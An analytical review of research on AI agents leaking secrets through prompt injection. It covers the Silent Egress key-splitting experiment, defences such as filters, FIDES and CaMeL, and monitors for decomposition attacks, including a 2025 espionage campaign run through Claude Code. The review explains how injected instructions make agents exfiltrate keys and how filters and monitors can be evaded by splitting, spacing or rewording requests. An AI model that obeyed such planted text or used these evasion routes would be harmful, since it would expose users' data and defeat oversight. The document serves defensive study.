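URL rules like those at OpenAI and Anthropic limit what an agent can put into a web address. An agent allowed to write its own addresses can send a whole key in one request, or split it across several requests, a few characters at a time. Lan and colleagues compared these methods in their Silent Egress experiment, published in February 2026. Splitting the key made the attack less reliable, but it's unclear from their data how well splitting hides the key from a monitor.

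### Whole and split leaks

The agent ran on the 7B version of Qwen2.5. In every run, the user asked it to summarise a web page. The page contained an instruction, presented as a routine connectivity check, to send the user's API key to the attacker's server. The key was in the model's context in readable form.

Lan and colleagues varied where the instructions appeared (the page's title, metadata, body or link text), whether the agent reached the page directly or through redirects, and whether the instructions were to send the whole key in one request or four pieces in four requests. They ran each of the 16 configurations 30 times, for 480 runs in total.

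In 423 runs (88%), at least one request reached the attacker's server. In 95% of those, the visible reply was harmless. The agent never contacted that server in 120 control runs with ordinary pages. Adding up the configurations gives this comparison:

| | Whole key | Key in four pieces |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 240 | 240 |
| Runs in which a request reached the attacker | 238 (99%) | 185 (77%) |
| Leak@1 | 0.967 | 0.263 |
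| Leak@3 | 0.967 | 0.158 |

Leak@*k* is the share of runs in which sensitive data appeared in the first *k* requests. Lan and colleagues emphasise that splitting cut Leak@1 by 73%, which they present as a gain in stealth.

Splitting also made the attack fail more often in all eight pairs of configurations, by between 10 and 37 percentage points. Lan and colleagues suggest that this is because the splitting instructions are longer and compete with the rest of the page for the model's attention, and because the model has to remember which piece comes next. A larger model would probably make fewer such mistakes, so these failures may not protect newer agents.

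### What the leak measures count

Leak@3 can't be lower than Leak@1 under the paper's definition, because sensitive data that appeared in the first request also appeared in the first three. Yet 63 split runs count as leaks at *k* = 1 and only 38 at *k* = 3. Lan and colleagues must have calculated at least one of the figures differently from how they describe it, perhaps by counting only runs with at least three requests.

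The Leak@1 figure is odd too. By definition it counts any fragment of the secret, so a split attack that works should count as a leak from its first request. But in 122 of the 185 split runs that contacted the attacker, the first request was scored as containing nothing sensitive. If the measure really counted fragments, most of these attacks began with a request that contained none of the secret, and the low score reflects failure rather than stealth. If it counted only longer pieces, the 63 positive runs may be those in which the model ignored the instruction to split. Either way, we can't tell from the 73% drop how many leaks a monitor would miss.

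The paper never reports the most useful number, the completion rate, which it defines as the share of split runs in which all four pieces arrived. The 77% in the table is an upper limit on that rate, since one request is enough for a run to count. If each of the four requests independently had a 90% chance of success, the attacker would get the complete key in 66% of runs.

Even the paper's worked example leaves out the last four digits of the key. It splits the 20-character key SECRET_API_KEY_12345 into SECR, ET_A, PI_K and EY_1.

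### The defence comparison

Lan and colleagues then tested eight defences, running each 30 times, and did another 30 runs without any defence. All these runs used instructions in the page's body, direct delivery and an unsplit key.

| Defence | Runs in which the agent tried to send data | Attempts blocked | Runs with a leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Warning in the system prompt | 67% | 0% | 67% |
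| Delimiters around web content | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Warning and delimiters | 57% | 0% | 57% |
| Domain allowlist | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Redirect and address rules | 83% | 100% | 0% |
| Keyword filter | 23% | 100% | 0% |
| Entropy filter | 0% | – | 0% |
| All of the above | 0% | – | 0% |

The warning told the model to treat web content as data and never as commands, and the delimiters marked that content as untrusted. Delimiters alone made no difference. Adding them to the warning reduced the number of runs that leaked from 20 to 17, which could easily be chance. Both defences rely on the model to obey one piece of text over another, so it makes sense that they worked less well than rules enforced by ordinary software.

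The allowlist's perfect score was guaranteed because it permitted four domains and the attacker's wasn't one of them. It should work equally well on split keys because it ignores the content, but like any such list, it could let data out through a trusted site that can store or forward it.

The other filters look weaker once we compare their rules with the attack. The redirect rules block any address whose path contains "collect", and the paper's example attack uses the path "/collect". An attacker could avoid that rule by changing one word. The keyword filter looks for "secret" and "api_key", which both appear in the sample key. It would miss a GitHub token, which contains neither, unless a keyword appeared elsewhere in the address. It would also miss all four fragments of the sample key.

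The entropy filter blocks values longer than ten characters that score above 4.0 bits per character. The sample key scores 3.85, because it repeats the letter E and the underscore. If the agent sent that key by itself, the filter should have let it through whole. The filter ignores four-character pieces, and they couldn't score above 2 bits anyway.

#### Why the agent seemed to stop trying

These filters check a request after the model has written it, so they shouldn't affect whether the model writes a first one. But the agent tried to send a request in every run with no filter, in 23% of runs with the keyword filter and in none with the entropy filter. Even the smaller drop, to 83% with the redirect rules, is hard to explain by chance. Under the same attack, the agent tried in all 90 runs across the main experiment, the undefended comparison and the allowlist test. If the redirect rules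 had no effect on attempts, all five runs without an attempt would fall among the 30 runs with those rules less than once in 1,000 times.

Lan and colleagues suggest that the model avoids random-looking values when it is being monitored. To do so, it would have to know about the filter, for example from the tool's description. The paper mentions no such description. An error message after a blocked request could discourage a second attempt, but the first would still count.

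Alternatively, the experiment may have recorded an attempt only when a filter flagged the request. That would explain why the entropy filter shows no attempts, since the sample key scores too low to trigger it. It would also mean that unflagged requests got through and the true leak rates were much higher than zero. However, this doesn't explain the last row, because the allowlist should have flagged any remaining attempt. A log of every request, flagged or not, would settle the matter.

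Even without this problem, zero leaks in 30 runs is compatible with a true leak rate of up to about 10%. Nobody ran the filters on split keys, so the paper's claim that splitting bypasses simple data loss prevention is an inference, though a sound one for these keyword and entropy rules. *The Framing Gap*, a later study of leaks by agents, doesn't test this either, because its agent takes a single step and a leak counts only if that step contains the whole secret.

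### Joining up the requests in a session

Lan and colleagues recommend correlating requests to detect split secrets, but they didn't build a monitor that does this. The task is easiest if the monitor has a copy of the secret, because it can then search each request for pieces of it and record which pieces have gone to which server.

A single four-character match is weak evidence of a leak. A 40-character key contains 37 overlapping four-character pieces, so a random four-character string of letters and digits matches one of them about once in 400,000 tries. A 100-character address contains 97 such strings, and a company may have 100 keys to protect, which raises the rate to about one false match in every 40 addresses.

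The monitor can wait until the matches cover half of one key and have all gone to the same server, which would rarely happen by accident. By then the attacker has 20 characters, but the other 20 still hold about 119 bits, far too many to guess. Waiting is riskier for a customer's address or a six-digit code, where half the secret may be enough.

This method fails if the pieces are too short. With two-character pieces, a random 100-character address contains about one match for any given key. After 40 harmless addresses, these accidental matches would cover most of the key.

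Joining is harder if the monitor has only the secret's format to go on. Suppose an agent has sent 50 four-digit numbers during a session, and the monitor must check whether any four of them form a card number. There are about 5.5 million ways to choose and order four of them, and about 550,000 of these would pass the Luhn test by chance. If the monitor joins only consecutive values, it has 47 combinations to check and would produce about five false matches. Checking consecutive values would be enough to catch pieces sent in order, as in the Silent Egress example, where each request also included the piece's number. An attacker could get around this check by sending dummy values between the pieces or using several servers.

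The monitor can also look for suspicious patterns without reconstructing the secret. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) suggests measuring the edit distance between prompts in a session, since a run of nearly identical prompts may be an attempt to extract a document bit by bit. The same check would flag four outgoing addresses that differ by only a few characters, but it would also flag an agent just reading pages 1 to 4 of search results.

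A monitor that keeps every request needs two megabytes of memory for a session of 1,000 two-kilobyte requests, or 20 gigabytes for 10,000 such sessions at once. It could save space by deleting old requests, but then an attacker could wait until the first piece is gone before sending the next. The stored requests may also contain secrets, so the company has to protect them.

#### A running total of leaked information

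Chauhan and Revankar (2026), in *Caught in the Act(ivation)*, tested a monitor that estimates how much each reply reveals about a secret and adds up the estimates. A small neural network compares the reply with the real secret and 16 false ones. If it gives the real secret a probability *q* of being the match, the reply scores

log₂(17*q*)

bits. A reply that reveals nothing leaves the network guessing, so *q* is 1/17 and the score is 0. If the network is certain, the score is log₂ 17 ≈ 4.1. The monitor blocks the reply once the total reaches ten bits, which takes at least three replies.

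They tested it on 50 artificial conversations of 20 turns, with between four and eight leaking turns in each. The monitor detected 90% of the attacks, on average at turn nine. The attacks it missed leaked early and ended before the total reached the limit. A guard model that judged each turn separately detected 12%, and a search for the secret's text detected none.

The running total had no false blocks, but each of the 50 conversations contained an attack, so this is little evidence of how it would treat long harmless sessions. If harmless turns averaged just 0.05 bits, the monitor would block such a session after 200 turns. The total also resets to zero in each new session, and it doesn't cover tool calls, which Chauhan and Revankar call a severe blind spot. The monitor would have to be extended to tool calls to catch the leaks in Silent Egress.

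Another part of their prototype reads the model's internal states before the reply begins and looks for signs that the model is about to use a credential, so it doesn't need to join the pieces of a split secret. It stayed accurate when the attacker asked for the secret encoded or in fragments, but it wrongly flagged 1.5% of harmless prompts.

### Labels that stay with the data

Joining is an attempt to recognise the secret after the agent has split it. Information-flow control instead attaches a label to the secret before the agent reads it, and restricts what the agent may do with anything derived from it. Passing labels from inputs to outputs is called taint tracking. Lan and colleagues only outlined this approach, but Microsoft researchers had already built such a system for agents in 2025, called FIDES. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025)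 describes it.

FIDES gives each piece of data two labels. An integrity label marks it as trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label lists who may read it. When the system combines data, the result gets the stricter label of each kind. If Alice, Bob and Carol may read one document, and Bob, Carol and Dan may read another, only Bob and Carol may read a summary of both. If either document is untrusted, the summary is also untrusted.

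It is hard to tell which inputs influenced a model's output, so the basic version of this approach assumes that all of them did. Suppose an agent's context contains an API key that only the user may read, along with an untrusted web page. Everything the model writes from then on is labeled as untrusted and readable only by the user. The fragment "SECR", a Base64 version of the key, and a paraphrase of it would all get the same labels as the full key.

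Before each tool call, ordinary software checks the labels against a policy. One rule permits actions with serious consequences only if nothing untrusted influenced them. Another permits sending data only to people who are allowed to read it. A request that sends "SECR" to the attacker breaks both rules, so the software can block the first piece without waiting for the other three.

The labels have to be right, though. By default, FIDES treats the user's messages and the developer's instructions as trusted and public. If a developer put a key in those instructions without changing its label, the second rule would allow the agent to send it anywhere, and only the first rule would prevent the leak.

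#### Hiding untrusted text from the planner

Under strict labelling, all of an agent's later output counts as untrusted once it has read a single web page, so it can't send an email even if the user asked for one.

FIDES avoids this by storing untrusted tool results in variables. The model that plans the task sees only a variable's name. It can, for example, tell a tool to send the variable's contents to the user's manager without reading them. If the task requires a summary of the text, a second, quarantined model without tools writes it, and the summary is stored in another variable. This follows the "dual LLM" pattern that Willison proposed in 2023.

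Some tasks depend on what the text says. If the user wants a calendar entry only when an email contains a meeting request, the planner needs to receive that information. FIDES can restrict the quarantined model's output to yes or no, which leaves an attacker little room for instructions. A policy may then accept the answer even though it came from an untrusted email. But if the policy lets such answers out freely, 128 of them can carry a 128-bit key, so it would also need to count them.

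#### CaMeL

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, separates planning from reading more strictly. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains that a privileged model reads the user's request and writes a short program for the whole task. A quarantined model extracts information from untrusted text when the program calls for it. An interpreter runs the program, records the sources and permitted readers of every value, and checks a policy before each tool call.

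In Nikolaou and colleagues' example, a program reads the messages in a channel, has the quarantined model find Bob's email address in them, and sends Bob a note about a meeting. A malicious message could make the quarantined model return the attacker's address, but it can't add a step to the program. The interpreter can still catch the false address if a policy forbids using values from untrusted sources, such as these messages, as recipients.

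CaMeL would have stopped the Silent Egress attack at the planning stage. The user asked only for a summary, so the program would fetch the page, have the quarantined model summarise it, and return the result. It would contain no step that sends data to another server, and the page couldn't add one to send the whole key or a quarter of it. The labels become necessary when the user's own request involves sending something.

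In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) welcomed CaMeL as a break from two and a half years of alarmingly little progress.

### How much security, and how many failed tasks

Both systems have been tested mainly on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in four simulated settings and a set of prompt injections planted in the data. When a GPT-4o agent had no protection, 152 injections succeeded. With FIDES and its policies, AgentDojo's automatic scoring still counted three successes, but Costa and colleagues examined them and concluded that none was a real breach. With the policy checks turned off, 21 injections succeeded, because the planner could open a variable and follow the instructions inside.

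The agents also completed fewer harmless tasks:

| Tasks completed with GPT-4o, no attack | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 75% | 70% | 99% | 93% |
| Labels and policies, no variables | 37% | 73% | 38% | 20% |
| FIDES | 59% | 41% | 53% | 48% |

Averaged over the four settings, task completion fell from 84% to 50% with FIDES, and to 42% without variables. Many of the failures were intended. For example, some banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policies are supposed to prevent. Other failures were mistakes by the model, such as mixing up variable names, which a better model makes less often. With OpenAI's o1, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%.

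Papers disagree on how much CaMeL reduces an agent's task performance. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes its performance on AgentDojo as comparable to that of an undefended agent. When *SecureClaw* (2026), which proposes a rival system, reran CaMeL on the benchmark, none of 629 attacks succeeded, but the agent completed only 29 of the 97 harmless tasks. SecureClaw's own system completed 59. The rerun used an adapted version of CaMeL, which may account for part of the difference. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) also reran CaMeL and found that it blocked every attack but completed far fewer tasks.

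That paper also shows how much CaMeL depends on its policies. With them turned off, 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded on one model. In two other trials, the user had asked the agent to read a file and follow it precisely. The privileged model wrote a program that read each instruction in the file and called the tool that the instruction named. This gave the attacker control over the agent's actions even though the privileged model never read the file.

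Policies can also be too loose. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) tested attacks that plant misleading data instead of instructions. With normal policies, CaMeL let 23.1% of them through. Strict policies stopped all of them, but according to the paper, complete policies are much harder to write for real workplaces than for a benchmark.

Labels may also fail to protect small secrets, because Costa and colleagues guarantee only that labelled data doesn't flow directly to the wrong place. An attacker may still learn something from the order or timing of the agent's tool calls. For example, an agent can reveal a character by choosing which of 36 links to open. The rule against untrusted influence can block that choice if a web page prompted it, provided the policy treats opening a link as an action with consequences.

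### Successors in 2026

Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, argue that the usual comparison is unfair to these systems because it sets an agent that must obey its policies without help against an unprotected agent that can do anything. In practice, companies often require a person to approve an unprotected agent's risky actions, so the researchers counted how many tasks an agent could finish without asking anyone.

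Their system, Prudentia, builds on FIDES but gives the planner the policies so that it can look for a plan that complies. On OpenAI's o3-mini, Prudentia finished 59.1% of AgentDojo's tasks without human approval, compared with 50.1% for FIDES and 24.3% for an ordinary agent that needed approval before every risky action.

Prudentia can also prompt the user to mark a piece of untrusted data as trusted. If an email contains a list of ten tasks, the user can approve the email once instead of approving ten actions. This saves time, but a user who overlooks a hidden instruction in the email also marks that instruction as trusted. In the experiments, users were assumed to make these decisions correctly.

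CaMeLoT, from Nikolaou and colleagues, checks CaMeL's program before any tool runs. It maps all the paths the program could take and tests each one against rules such as "never send a message to an untrusted recipient". If a path breaks a rule, the model gets a description of the problem and can rewrite the program. This avoids stopping halfway through a long task. But the map simplifies loops, so the check sometimes rejects safe programs. Rules that depend on actual values, such as who may read a particular document, can only be checked while the program runs.

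Writing the whole program in advance gets harder as tasks get longer. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer through its screen. The agents' plans averaged 41 tool calls and 213 lines of code, compared with about five calls and 52 lines on AgentDojo, because the model had to prepare for many possible screen states.

#### Labels lost between agents and sessions

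A label protects a fragment only if every component passes the label on. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) found in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* that CaMeL's protection fails when one agent calls another. In their test, three agents, all using CaMeL, handled a user's request to send a colleague a summary of job applicants on Slack. The first read the applicants' database, the second summarised the data, and the third sent the message. The first two agents treated an instruction hidden in the database as untrusted data, but the second included it in its request to the third. The third treated that request as coming from its user and emailed the applicants' details to the attacker.

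The new protocol sends instructions and data between agents through separate channels and keeps the labels on the data. In a larger benchmark, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent, and none with the new protocol. The benchmark shows little practical gain over ordinary CaMeL, although the Slack example proves that the gap is real. The new protocol also completed fewer tasks, but the drop was smaller with stronger models.

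Labels can disappear between sessions too. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that saves a confidential forecast in its memory and uses it in a report three days later. If the memory stores the text without its label, the second session has no record of where the forecast came from. The paper's tool, NeuroTaint, keeps the origin with the stored text. It also compares meanings to recognise rewritten data, and tests whether an action would still have happened without the suspicious source.

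On its own benchmark of 400 scenarios, NeuroTaint reached an F1 of 0.928 in tracing data from source to action, compared with 0.522 for FIDES. One reason for the gap is that a rule based on labels alone also flags harmless research reports that draw on a web page. However, NeuroTaint works from logs after the agent has finished, so it can explain a split leak but not prevent one. It also has to recognise a connection between source and action that FIDES assumes, and a four-character fragment has very little meaning for it to compare.

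Despite these gaps, information-flow control has reached commercial software. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced in May that FIDES was available in its Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents. In June, Microsoft described prototypes for its command-line coding assistant and for MCP that ask the user only when it matters, for example when an action might show information to someone who didn't have access to it. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) still lists the time that tracking adds and the difficulty of deciding when it is safe to relax a label as unsolved problems. Labels are also little help against a user who splits a harmful task instead of a secret, because each answer goes to the person who asked for it.

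## Harmful tasks spread over many requests

Labels can track a secret through every fragment, but a harmful task may contain nothing to label. In a decomposition attack, a user splits a harmful task into requests that a model would grant to almost anyone, then combines the answers. Anthropic's exchange classifier can catch a split request that the model reassembles within one conversation. If the user reassembles the pieces instead, monitors may have no harmful output to detect.

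### Why judging single requests fails

Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, created 253 harmful tasks for agents, such as stealing data or tampering with invoices, and had a language model divide each into about six subtasks. They showed each subtask on its own to three guard models. On average, the guards rated 96.5% to 97.3% of the subtasks harmless.

If a guard has an independent 3% chance of flagging each subtask, it flags at least one subtask in about 17% of six-subtask attacks. Even then, it blocks only that request, which the attacker can rephrase. The researchers wrote the subtasks to look harmless, so these figures apply to a careful attacker, and a careless one would probably do worse.

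Splitting a task also makes models less likely to refuse. In *Magnet*, Isak and Dressman (2026) gave nine models the pieces of two harmful tasks. The attacks succeeded in 18.7% of runs with all the pieces in one prompt, 26% with the pieces sent one after another in the same conversation, and 37.4% with each piece sent in a new conversation. Two of the models showed no meaningful increase. An attack counted as successful if it earned half the points on a checklist, so many of these attackers would still have lacked something they needed.

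### Judging all the requests so far

A cumulative monitor assesses what each new request would achieve in combination with the earlier ones. Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues proposed such a monitor in 2025 and built a dataset, DecomposedHarm, to test it. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) reuses the part of the dataset about agents, which has 582 harmful tasks and 583 harmless ones. Each harmful task consists of three to thirteen requests, with a median of seven. A label marks the request at which the goal becomes achievable, and the original scoring counts any flag up to that point as a success.

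Suppose a harmful task is spread over seven requests, and the sixth is labeled as the point where the goal comes within reach. The first six requests are harmless questions when checked separately, so a monitor needs to be cumulative to check them together by that point.

The cumulative monitor processes more text because it rereads all earlier requests and answers at each step. If each request and its answer take 1,000 tokens, it processes 28,000 tokens over seven requests, compared with 7,000 for separate checks. Over 50 requests, it processes 1,275,000 tokens, compared with 50,000. Storing the computations on earlier text, as Anthropic's exchange classifier does, avoids most of the repetition.

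#### Unrelated requests in between

Yueh-Han and colleagues also mixed unrelated requests into the harmful series, which made the attacks harder to recognise. Pramod and colleagues built a similar test by inserting a harmless request between consecutive requests with probability one half. A series of seven requests has six gaps, so it gains three harmless requests on average.

An attack spread over enough requests no longer fits into the monitor's memory. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) assumes a monitor that can hold 30 requests. If it keeps the latest 30, an attacker can space out the harmful pieces so that the monitor never holds enough of them at once. The paper's improved version keeps the most suspicious requests instead. This works if the harmful pieces look at least slightly more suspicious than ordinary requests, which is doubtful for subtasks like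 those of Kothamasu and colleagues.

Giving a monitor more history doesn't always help. Pramod and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Hills and colleagues in which a coding agent spread a hidden task over several pull requests. Monitors that only received more history missed the task, while one that tracked growing suspicion caught it.

#### Flagging at the right moment

Pramod and colleagues also measured when monitors flag a conversation. They count a flag as timely if it falls between the point where the agent first commits to something harmful and the point where it completes the overall goal. In one example, the agent commits at message 25 to sending a deceptive email and sends the stolen data at message 68. A flag at message 1 would interrupt a user who had not yet done anything wrong, and a flag at message 71 would come after the theft.

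Monitors that judged the agent's actions gave a randomly chosen decomposition attack a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen harmless conversation about 95% of the time. But all 17 monitor configurations were poor at placing their first flag inside the window. Such monitors are therefore more useful for choosing which conversations a human should review than for deciding when to stop an agent. The conversations were also artificial, since one language model wrote the agent's messages and simulated its tools.

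### The espionage campaign of 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) describes a real attack of this kind. A group that Anthropic believes was sponsored by the Chinese state used Claude Code against about 30 targets, including technology companies and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them.

The group's software divided each attack into small technical tasks, such as scanning a network or testing a password, and assigned them to separate instances of Claude. Each task looked legitimate by itself. The operators also claimed to work for security firms that were testing their clients' defences. Only the group's software tracked the whole attack, so the instances lacked the context that would have revealed its purpose.

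Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 and credits the detection to the sustained nature of the activity. Logan Graham, who leads Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, said in a written statement for a December 2025 hearing that the group had spread the work over many accounts (House Committee on Homeland Security, *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape*, 2026). One of Anthropic's automated systems triggered an immediate human investigation. These systems include classifiers for cyberattacks and YARA rules, which are text patterns that security teams use to recognise malware.

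Graham's statement does not specify whether a single suspicious request or a pattern over time triggered the alarm, though the emphasis on sustained activity suggests a pattern. Either way, the automated system only flagged the activity. People then had to work out how far the operation extended and which accounts belonged to it.

Anthropic detected the campaign within two weeks of the first confirmed offensive activity and banned accounts over the following ten days as it identified them, so some accounts may have stayed active for more than three weeks. In Anthropic's examples, Claude took one to four hours to find and exploit a weakness and two to six hours to extract a database. At that speed, it can complete a break-in within a day, so detection within two weeks could limit the campaign but not prevent the first intrusions.

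Anthropic responded by improving its cyber classifiers and starting work on earlier detection of autonomous attacks. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports on further operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, in seven areas including cyberattacks, fraud and biological misuse. These cases show that its monitoring catches some attackers, but the share it catches is unknown because nobody can count the operations Anthropic missed.

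### Watching an account over time

Some misuse is visible only in a user's overall pattern of activity. If Claude clicks a button on a website, the user may be testing the site or running a click farm, which defrauds advertisers with fake clicks. Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, in *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, describe how Anthropic monitors such activity:

1. A language model condenses each interaction, which may be hundreds of thousands of tokens long, into a few hundred tokens on what the user wanted and what happened.
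2. A model reads hundreds of these summaries together, usually all from one user, and writes a report with a harm rating and references to particular interactions.
3. If the rating is high enough, a person reads the report, checks the interactions it refers to along with a random sample, and can have the user warned or banned.

500 summaries of 300 tokens each take 150,000 tokens, which fits into a single prompt for many models. The method can also find harms that nobody listed in advance. For example, Anthropic's system flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, although its instructions didn't explicitly cover them.

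Anthropic's reviewers found 96% of the summaries of single interactions accurate enough to judge harm, and 98% complete enough. Completeness is harder to judge when a task is split over many requests, because a summary may leave out a detail that seems irrelevant at the time but is needed to recognize harm when later requests arrive.

#### A checklist for each account

Isak and Dressman raise the same objection to compressed histories. Their own monitor, Magnet, starts from a list of the components that each kind of attack needs, written by experts. After each session, a language model reads the assistant's output and marks every component it contains with a 1 and the others with a 0. Magnet then combines the sessions, so that the account has a 1 wherever any session had one:

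| | Component A | Component B | Component C | Component D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday's session | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tuesday's session | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Friday's session | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Account total | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Magnet flags an account once the account has a chosen share of the components. With a threshold of three out of four, this user would not be flagged yet. Neither harmless sessions nor repeated requests change the total.

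On 336 test scenarios, Magnet caught 75.0% of attacks, compared with 44.6% for a monitor that judged each session alone. A third monitor, which looked at the 20 most suspicious messages across all of a user's sessions, caught 72.0%. Precision was about 95% for all three. Most of the improvement came from looking across sessions, and the checklist added little.

The checklist did help when the attacker flooded the history with copies of one session. With 25 copies, the 20-message monitor caught 43% of attacks, down from 59%, while Magnet caught 66%, down from 73%.

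Magnet can detect only attacks that experts have already broken down into components. Its marks on an account also never expire, so it could wrongly flag long-standing customers. Suppose an attack needs five components, and a harmless session has a 1% chance of containing any given one. After 200 sessions, an account has an 87% chance of having any particular component and a 49% chance of having all five. Isak and Dressman's test, which added harmless sessions to an attack, doesn't measure this risk. Letting old marks expire would reduce it, but would also help an attacker who spreads an attack over a long period.

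#### Too late for the first outputs

Monitoring over time can detect a pattern only after several outputs, and by then the user already has them. The provider can't take them back by banning the user or through a milder response, such as Anthropic's option to disable computer use for accounts that show signs of misuse.

A provider can still stop a decomposed task, however, after answering some of the requests. If the early pieces are harmless by themselves, it only has to withhold one that the attacker needs and can't get elsewhere. To do that, it has to check the account's history before answering each request. For image generators, *Innocent Panels, Hateful Stories* (2026) recommends evaluating the combined meaning of all the user's requests in the session before making each picture, because a series of innocent pictures can tell a hateful story.

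A full review before every answer would be slow. A provider could instead update each account's checklist after every session and run the extra check only on accounts that already have most of an attack's components.

### Joining evidence from several accounts

The espionage group used many accounts, and neither Magnet nor a summary of one user's activity would connect them. In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) built a similar attack for testing. A weaker model directed stronger agents in separate accounts without telling them the goal. The weaker model solved none of a set of hard cybersecurity exercises alone, but 37% to 40% with the stronger agents' help. At modest false positive rates, an ordinary monitor caught nearly every attack that stayed in one conversation but only about 20% of the distributed ones.

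Their own monitor gives each request a suspicion score. It then converts the conversation into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and adds the conversation to a cluster of similar ones from any account. If the request is suspicious enough, or its cluster contains several moderately suspicious conversations, a second language model reads the most suspicious conversations in the cluster together and decides whether to allow the request.

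The monitor compares each conversation with cluster centres instead of every earlier conversation, which keeps it fast. About 99% of traffic has negligible extra delay. The rest mostly waits for the second model.

| Harmless traffic per unit of attack traffic | Monitor | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations interrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | One conversation at a time | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Across accounts | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
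| 100 | One conversation at a time | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Across accounts | 65.8% | 1.47% |

The new monitor also caught attacks about 30% earlier. Brown and colleagues report that the monitor's advantage shrinks as harmless traffic grows very large, although these two comparisons don't show that. On a real service, attacks would be far rarer than one in a hundred, so nearly all interruptions would be false alarms.

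Six testers with full access to the monitor attacked it for two months. They found that varying file names or vocabulary could scatter related requests over several clusters, so the final version searches a group of related clusters. The monitor also caught ordinary jailbreaks, because the testers tried variants of the same prompt from different accounts. This supports the UK AI Security Institute's advice to look for patterns across many interactions.

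### When nothing links the accounts

Clustering works only if the pieces of an attack resemble each other more than they resemble other traffic. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, examine what happens when they don't. Three new accounts that each ask for a different piece of a program may belong to three programmers with separate projects, or to one person who will combine the pieces. If the requests are identical in both cases, a monitor that sees only the requests has to treat them the same way, however intelligent it is.

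The monitor can still block one essential piece for everyone, at the expense of harmless users who want it too. For a single task and an attacker who asks only once, Sun and colleagues prove that the lowest possible success rate for the attack is

1 − *B*/*D*

or zero if *B* is larger than *D*. *D* is the number of harmless requests for the piece that harmless users want least, and *B* is the average number of harmless requests the monitor may block. If harmless users request the three pieces 50, 20 and 10 times, *D* is 10. A monitor that may block two harmless requests can therefore stop the attack only 20% of the time.

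Monitoring works better when harmless users have established accounts and the attacker doesn't, because the monitor can then be stricter with new accounts. In the researchers' data, this stopped all single-attempt attacks while blocking about 0.8% of the harmless requests for the same functions. When the harmless accounts were equally new, 17.5% of those requests were blocked.

Retries remove most of that advantage. Even when harmless requests came from established accounts and the monitor could block at most 1% of them, attackers succeeded 37% of the time with two attempts per piece and 92% with sixteen.

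Sun and colleagues also tested practical monitors on 91 programming tasks and 11,393 harmless requests for the same functions. They allowed each monitor to block at most 1% of those requests and 0.5% of unrelated traffic. A cumulative judge modelled on Yueh-Han and colleagues' stayed within both limits but let 97.6% of attacks succeed. On new kinds of task, it cut attack success to 2.5% only by blocking 65% of the harmless requests for the same functions. When held to the same limits, an adapted version of Brown and colleagues' monitor blocked nothing.

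The two papers reach different conclusions partly because they used different harmless traffic. Brown and colleagues hid attacks among general coding and web conversations, whereas Sun and colleagues compared each piece of an attack with harmless requests for exactly the same thing. A real service has both kinds of traffic, so cross-account monitoring should work better for attacks with unusual pieces than for those made of everyday programming tasks. Sun and colleagues generated their harmless requests with language models, so their results don't show how often real users' harmless requests match pieces of an attack.

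#### Other providers and other sources

An attacker can also split a task between AI companies, or use an open model on a private computer for some of the pieces, so that no provider's history contains the whole task. After the espionage campaign, Anthropic shared technical indicators of the attacks with other AI developers. These help the developers recognise the same group, but they don't reveal when harmless-looking questions sent to different companies are parts of one task.

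Some pieces of a harmful task never pass through an AI system. If an attacker finds two facts in a textbook and asks a model only for the third, even a complete record of all AI conversations would contain only one harmless question from that attacker.

### The privacy cost of keeping histories

All these monitors depend on records of what users have done, and most of those users have done nothing wrong. A provider that deletes each conversation when it ends can't judge a user's requests over several weeks. Keeping records longer makes that possible but exposes more people if someone steals or misuses the records.

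A summary is shorter than the original text but can be just as sensitive, since one sentence can reveal an illness as clearly as the full conversation. Anthropic therefore applies the same access rules to both. Sumers and colleagues also note that human review of traffic that no classifier has flagged raises privacy concerns. Their reports limit this by directing reviewers to a few interactions, but a model still has to process all users' interactions.

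Magnet could work with much less stored data. A checklist of 200 components takes 25 bytes per account, and the provider could delete the conversations once it had filled in the list. But a reviewer could not then check whether a mark was correct, and a wrongly accused user would have no evidence to contest the mark.

Monitoring across accounts intrudes further, because a model compares the conversations of people who may be unconnected. Sun and colleagues suggest reliable identity checks, payment requirements and rate limits to make new accounts harder to use for attacks. They acknowledge that these measures make access harder and can reduce privacy. An identity check, for example, would exclude people without documents and deter those with good reasons to stay anonymous.

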